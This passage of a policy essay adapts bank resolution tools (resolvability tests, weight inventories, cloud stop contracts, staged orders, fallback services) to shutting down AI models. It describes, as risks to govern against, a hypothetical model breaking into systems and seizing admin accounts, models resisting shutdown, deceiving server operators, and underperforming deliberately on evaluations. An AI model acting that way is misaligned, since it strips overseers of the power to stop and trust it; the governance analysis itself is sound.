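|---|---|---|
| Assessment of whether a shutdown is feasible and credible | Resolvability assessment | In part, as a duty to file shutdown procedures |
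| Separate legal control of weights, training and customer service | Holding companies and ring-fencing | A different split, for financial and competition reasons |
| Money for a wind-down | Loss-absorbing debt and cash reserves | Yes, but to keep services running or to penalise inaction |
| Cloud contracts with a duty to stop | Service contracts that survive resolution | As emergency orders to infrastructure companies |
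| Inventory of weight copies and computing sites | Service maps and timed data requests | In part, through the tracking of AI chips |
| Fallback services for critical customers | Continuity of critical functions | Yes, for public services |
| Staged orders with deadlines and appeal | Section 3A directions and the American sanctions | In part |

### Testing whether a shutdown would work

The British test of feasibility and credibility applies well to AI shutdown. A shutdown is feasible if everyone who has to act could stop every copy of the model within a set time. It is credible if stopping the model would do so little harm that an official would be willing to give the order. A developer able to stop every copy in time could still fail on credibility if hospitals would lose a service they need.

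The Bank of England must not assume a public rescue when it assesses a bank. A similar rule for AI would bar the assessor from assuming that the model will co-operate or that the developer's own monitoring is accurate.

ControlAI's licensing plan would partly apply this approach to AI developers. They would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, and their applications would have to include shutdown procedures. Under the plan, the authority should also run timed tests, some of them without notice.

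The tests should involve the people who would have to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February at a station near Boston. Passengers walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he later died.

Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified independently. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis involved no stop. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but did not, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, while for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal authority. The 80% figure may overstate how often dangerous behaviour goes unstopped, because incidents stopped early may never become public. But the difference between agents and the other harms suggests that a new legal power alone would not be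 enough for agents.

### Separate companies for weights, training and customers

An authority could order a developer to put its weights in one company, training in another and customer service in a third. The weights company would license the model to the other two and could withdraw the licence. If the customer service company went bankrupt, its creditors could not sell the weights. The authority could also take control of the weights company without running the whole business, as the Bank of England could with a clearing house that has its own holding company.

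*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 US law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. It would bar companies that develop AI from owning data centres, chip businesses or cloud services. Alphabet would probably have to sell Google Cloud, and Microsoft would spin out its cloud business, Azure. The proposal aims to stop cloud and chip companies from financing an AI bubble, and nobody appears to have proposed such a split to make shutdown easier. Its effect on shutdown would be mixed, because an independent cloud company might be more willing to cut off a developer that refused to stop, but more shutdowns would depend on contracts between companies.

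Bankruptcy is the better reason to put the weights in a separate company. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that it is hard to tell what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its code and data may be tied up with licensed components and other firms' infrastructure. Separating the weights would settle part of that question in advance. But it would do little to stop a running model, and three companies with different managers might act more slowly than one. Ring-fencing cost British banks billions, so an authority should probably try the cheaper requirements first.

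### Money for a wind-down

A developer that has to withdraw its only model loses its income but must still pay people to guard the stored weights, investigate what went wrong and help customers switch. Loss-absorbing debt would not provide the cash for this work. If the work costs $20 million a month for six months, the developer needs $120 million in an account that its lenders cannot claim.

The reserve might also make managers slightly more willing to carry out a shutdown. If they expect it to bankrupt the company, they have a strong reason to delay. But $120 million would not replace the lost profits, so they would still have most of their reason to delay.

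An article in Lawfare gives another argument for collecting money in advance. A company cannot pay damages beyond what it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent harm greater than that, and the victims bear the losses it cannot cover. New Consensus' industry fund and Mengesha's bonds would both collect money beforehand, but neither would pay for ending a service, because the fund would keep a failed developer's services running and the bonds would penalise inaction.

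### Cloud contracts with a duty to stop

Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account or limit its access to chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. An authority could require a developer's hosting contracts to oblige the cloud company to stop a particular model on a valid order. The contract would name the officials who can give the order, explain how the host checks that it is genuine and set a time limit. It should also protect a host that obeys an order later found to be mistaken, because otherwise the host's lawyers would advise it to wait.

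Perez would go further and give the government emergency authority over infrastructure companies. Developers and hosts would also have a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at each site where this is possible. This would help when nobody knows whose model is causing the trouble. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's models without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

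A data centre abroad may have no legal duty to obey a British or American authority, but its owner can accept that duty by contract, much as foreign counterparties agree to respect a British stay on derivatives. This protection would be lost if the developer moved to a host that had not signed such a contract, so the authority would have to restrict the developer to hosts that had. It would also have to inspect any data centres the developer runs itself.

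### An inventory of copies and sites

An inventory would record where each copy of the weights is, who can run it and when somebody last checked. It should include backups, partly trained versions and partners' copies, and the model must not be able to edit the inventory. An assessor could compare the inventory with cloud bills and network records of large transfers to find copies the developer had forgotten.

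*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends related measures, including tracking the location of AI chips and requiring cloud services to verify customers' identities. According to the paper, a shutdown becomes much harder once a model has spread to personal computers, so an inventory is most useful while it is still complete.

### Fallback services for critical customers

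In *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (West Hawaii Today, 2024), Frazier used the history of bank bailouts to argue that governments should not depend too heavily on any one AI model. He wanted public service providers to keep "analog processes" for emergencies. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand, or test a model from another developer. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that organisations need a formal protocol for withdrawing an AI system, because removing it does not correct its biased decisions or stop other work from depending on it.

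*Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns that companies may also hesitate to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. The paper gives two early examples of models that companies did withdraw, Microsoft's offensive chatbot Tay and Meta's Galactica, which made things up. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that AI developers have a strategic interest in exploiting the idea that they are too big to fail. A developer that gains from seeming indispensable is unlikely to help its customers find substitutes unless a regulator requires it.

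### Orders in stages

AI companies already restrict customers' access in steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic has documented procedures for slowing, suspending and ending a customer's access, and that OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model. An authority could apply similar steps to the model itself and add the deadlines and appeals used in banking. The periods below are illustrative.

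| Order | Time to comply | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an impediment | Four months to propose a remedy | Before the order takes effect |
| Slow the model or disable a capability | One day | Decision within two weeks; the order stands meanwhile |
| End customers' access | Four hours | Decision within one week; the order stands meanwhile |
| Stop all computation, including internal use | One hour | Automatic court review within three days; the order stands meanwhile |

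The emergency orders take effect before any appeal, as in Lieu's bill, but a judge should review more drastic orders sooner. In an emergency, the authority could go straight to the last step. Anthropic has already faced a very short deadline, with 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

An order should also include the conditions for resuming the model's operation. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

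### An assessment of one developer

A hypothetical developer sells access to one model, which runs at twelve data centres. An authority wants to know whether the developer could stop the model at all twelve within four hours, even if it had lost control of its administrator accounts.

| Location of the weights | Copies | On the developer's list? | How the model or copy could be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
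| Cloud company A, five data centres | 5 | Yes | Company A acts on a verified phone call |
| Cloud company B, four data centres | 4 | Yes | Company B acts on a verified phone call |
| Cloud company C, three data centres | 3 | Yes | Company C insists on a court order |
| Main backup | 1 | Yes | Staff can lock it |
| Old backup in a forgotten storage account | 1 | No | Nobody is responsible for it |
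| Research partner's servers | 1 | No | Only the partner can stop it |

The developer believes it has thirteen copies, but the assessor finds all fifteen by checking storage bills and licences. Sixty hospitals also use the model to check 6,000 scans a day for urgent problems, and their own staff could check only 4,000. The authority concludes that a shutdown is neither feasible nor credible, and it rejects the developer's offer to write a better manual. It then issues an order for each impediment.

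| Impediment | Order |
|---|---|
| Company C will not stop the model without a court order | Within four months, amend the contract so that Company C stops the model within an hour of a valid order, or leave its data centres |
| The inventory omits two copies | Within one month, delete the forgotten backup and agree with the partner that it will stop its copy on a valid order; record every new copy on the day someone makes it |
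| The hospitals have no substitute | Within six months, arrange for them to use another developer's older model and test the switch; sign up no new hospitals until the test succeeds |

The authority could have ordered the developer to leave Company C immediately, but an amended contract would achieve the same result at a lower cost. Like the restriction on Wells Fargo's acquisitions, the ban on new hospital customers stops the problem from growing, and it does so without taking the model away from anyone who already depends on it.

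### The same shutdown before and after the changes

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the authority learns that the model has broken into outside systems and changed the passwords on the developer's administrator accounts. The authority orders a complete stop. The developer immediately cuts off customers through a separate system it can still use.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies A and B stop the model | Monday, 11 a.m. | Monday, 9:40 a.m. |
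| Company C stops the model | Thursday, 9 a.m., after a court order | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| The partner stops its copy | The following Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| Staff secure the backups | Main backup on Monday; forgotten backup on Friday | The one remaining backup on Monday, 10 a.m. |
| Hospitals have a substitute | After ten days | Monday, 11 a.m. |
| Largest backlog of scans | 20,000 | About 170 |

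Without the changes, the last copy of the model keeps running for a week, and the hospitals fall behind by 2,000 scans a day. Officials who foresaw that backlog might not have given the order on Monday, and the model would have kept breaking into other systems while they debated.

After the changes, every known copy stops within an hour. The hospitals manage without a model for two hours, and if scans arrive steadily day and night, about 170 are waiting by 11 a.m. The older model can check 2,500 scans a day, so staff and model together can handle 6,500 a day and clear the backlog in about eight hours.

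The improvement depends on a complete inventory. If the model had sent its weights to a computer that nobody knew about, all fourteen remaining copies would still have stopped by 10 a.m., and the shutdown would have looked like a success. So officials would have to keep watching for signs of the model afterwards.

### Ending a service instead of preserving one

The comparison with bank resolution can still hold even though a shutdown ends a service that resolution would preserve, because a fallback keeps the function going while the model stops. The hospitals need their scans checked, but not necessarily by that particular model. Bank authorities do something similar when they close a small bank for good and deposit insurance pays its customers.

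This reply works only if there is an adequate substitute. If the newest model is the only one that can do a job, officials have to choose between the danger of running it and the harm of losing it. They can learn through preparation how large that harm would be, but they still have to make the choice.

### A system that works against its own shutdown

A bank's managers may delay or hide problems, but its computer systems do not try to prevent a bail-in. Perez points out that a sufficiently capable AI system might evade or resist an attempt to stop it. Anthropic's published rules forbid its models to resist being shut down, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), but the rules do not guarantee that the models will comply.

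The possibility that a model will resist shutdown is also a strong argument for structural requirements. A cloud company can turn off its servers without the model's co-operation, and a model cannot alter an inventory it has no access to. These preparations would matter less if developers could rely on every model to stop when told.

Even so, resistance is the most serious difference between banks and AI systems, because it weakens the tests. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. A model might stop promptly in every drill and behave differently in an emergency. It might also deceive the people who control the servers. Tests of the hosts and their equipment would still be informative, but a model's good behaviour in a drill should count for little.

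### Copies that no order can reach

Structural requirements bind only the developer and its partners, so they do not cover anyone else who runs published or stolen weights. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, notes that a developer cannot even observe incidents involving a model once its weights are public.

The best reply to this objection is that timing matters just as much in banking, where authorities require banks to issue bail-in bonds years before a failure. An AI authority could likewise check a developer's security, and review any plan to publish weights, before any copy is stolen or released. The objection still holds for copies already in circulation, and governments would need other defences against those.

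### Models that change faster than assessments

A developer might release several models and move them to new data centres in the year between two assessments on the Bank of England's normal schedule. Mehta would address this by reassessing a model whenever its reach changes. The model's risk score would be its effective training computation multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. If a developer connected a model to many more customers' systems and its reach factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5, its score would rise fivefold, and stricter controls would apply before the next annual review.

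Regulating the developer instead of each model, as a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal recommends, also helps because hosting contracts, inventories and emergency contacts can stay in place when one model replaces another. The speed of AI development is therefore a weak argument against assessment, though it is a good reason not to assess on a fixed schedule. A new host, a new licensee or a large jump in capability could each trigger a new assessment instead.

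### Authorities without experience

Bank authorities assess whether a bank could be resolved, but no authority has made a similar assessment of whether an AI developer could carry out a shutdown. In the US, the obvious candidate to do this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates frontier models. The think tank Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic safety assessments, and Mehta adds that CAISI has no enforcement powers. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, modelled on the body that oversees US stockbrokers.

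Khan sees another danger in OpenAI's framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the safeguard would be most likely to fail when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. It would make sense to treat missed deadlines for shutdown assessments the same way.

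Bank authorities also had to learn by doing, and they had far more firms to cover. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess them directly. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape control, but it is easy to check whether twelve data centres stop within an hour. Outside evaluators may also gain experience soon, because Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to giving them permanent, employee-level access. For now the objection holds against ambitious orders, such as splitting up a developer, but it is much less convincing against drills and inventories.

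### The burden on one country's firms

If only one country imposed these requirements, its developers would face costs that foreign competitors avoided, and some customers might move their computing elsewhere. Mehta points to the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks but leaves national supervisors to apply them. AI authorities could similarly recognise each other's assessments. Mengesha considers a global agreement unrealistic for now, but argues that countries can start with compatible procedures and that even partial co-ordination helps those that take part. A country could also apply its rules to foreign developers that sell there, as the US does with foreign banks.

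The objection is stronger for some requirements than for others. If the developer with a $120 million reserve could otherwise earn three percentage points more on that money, holding the reserve would cost it $3.6 million a year. A large developer could afford that, along with an inventory and regular drills. Splitting the company or leaving a major cloud provider could cost far more, and a government acting alone would have good reason to hesitate before ordering either.
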